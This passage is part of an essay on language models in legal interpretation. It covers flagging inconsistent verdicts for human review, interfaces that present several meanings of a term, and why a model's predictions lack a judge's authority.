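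Designers can also use inconsistency as a warning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a system for moderating online content that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. If GPT-4's verdicts on the insurance scenarios had been accepted only when at least eight of the nine matched, 70 of the 138 scenarios would have gone to a person. That would be worthwhile if those were the scenarios that divided people, but GPT-4's verdicts on some of them probably varied because it had trouble with the word "not". A model that handled negation perfectly might send far fewer scenarios to a person, and could still fail to flag a case like Belinda's, where GPT-4 confidently disagreed with most people.

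Other remedies change what the user sees. A model could list the main interpretations with a reason for each, ask which one the user means, or decline to choose. The paper suggests rewarding these behaviours during training, which currently tends to favour a single confident answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use Newsom's two opinions to argue that interface design affects how judges use a model's output. If a chatbot had shown Newsom three meanings of "landscaping", two of which covered the trampoline, the list would have given him something to reason about and, as intended, made him choose among them.

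### Prediction and authority

Even if a model correctly predicts that 70% of visitors would call the scooter a vehicle, somebody still has to decide how much the majority's view matters, as with Tobia's surveys.

Hude recognises this limit and would use language models to inform judges, not to replace them, because judges decide cases with authority and are responsible for their decisions, whereas models only make predictions. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that people generally accept a judge's opinion because it reasons from legal sources to a conclusion. Experiments have shown that models can produce persuasive legal prose without reasoning this way.

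Judges, like models, don't always disclose what influenced their decisions. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their explanations, though it seems to have influenced them. GPT-4o's explanations were no more revealing. When Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction as before and added some policy reasons. The difference between a judge and a model therefore lies more in the judge's authority and the losing side's chance to appeal than in disclosure.

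A model would not gain that authority by predicting judges instead of ordinary people. In Hart's game, a player might predict the scorer's ruling, but the scorer can't settle a doubtful run by predicting their own ruling. Similarly, a lawyer can sensibly use a model to estimate a client's chances in court, but a judge who asked it how judges would rule, and simply adopted the answer, would have given the parties a forecast instead of a decision.

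A council could, however, give a model authority by enacting that "vehicle" means anything that a named version of a named model classifies as a vehicle when asked in a fixed form of words. The ban on the scooter would then come from the bylaw, as with the 250-watt limit, and visitors could check their own machines at home. But the councillors would be approving thousands of answers that nobody had seen, whereas they could have read the 250-watt definition before voting for it. Approving unseen answers is a fairly extreme version of what Hart called settling questions in the dark. The answers would also depend on whether the person describing the scooter called it "a child's toy" or "a motorised two-wheeler".
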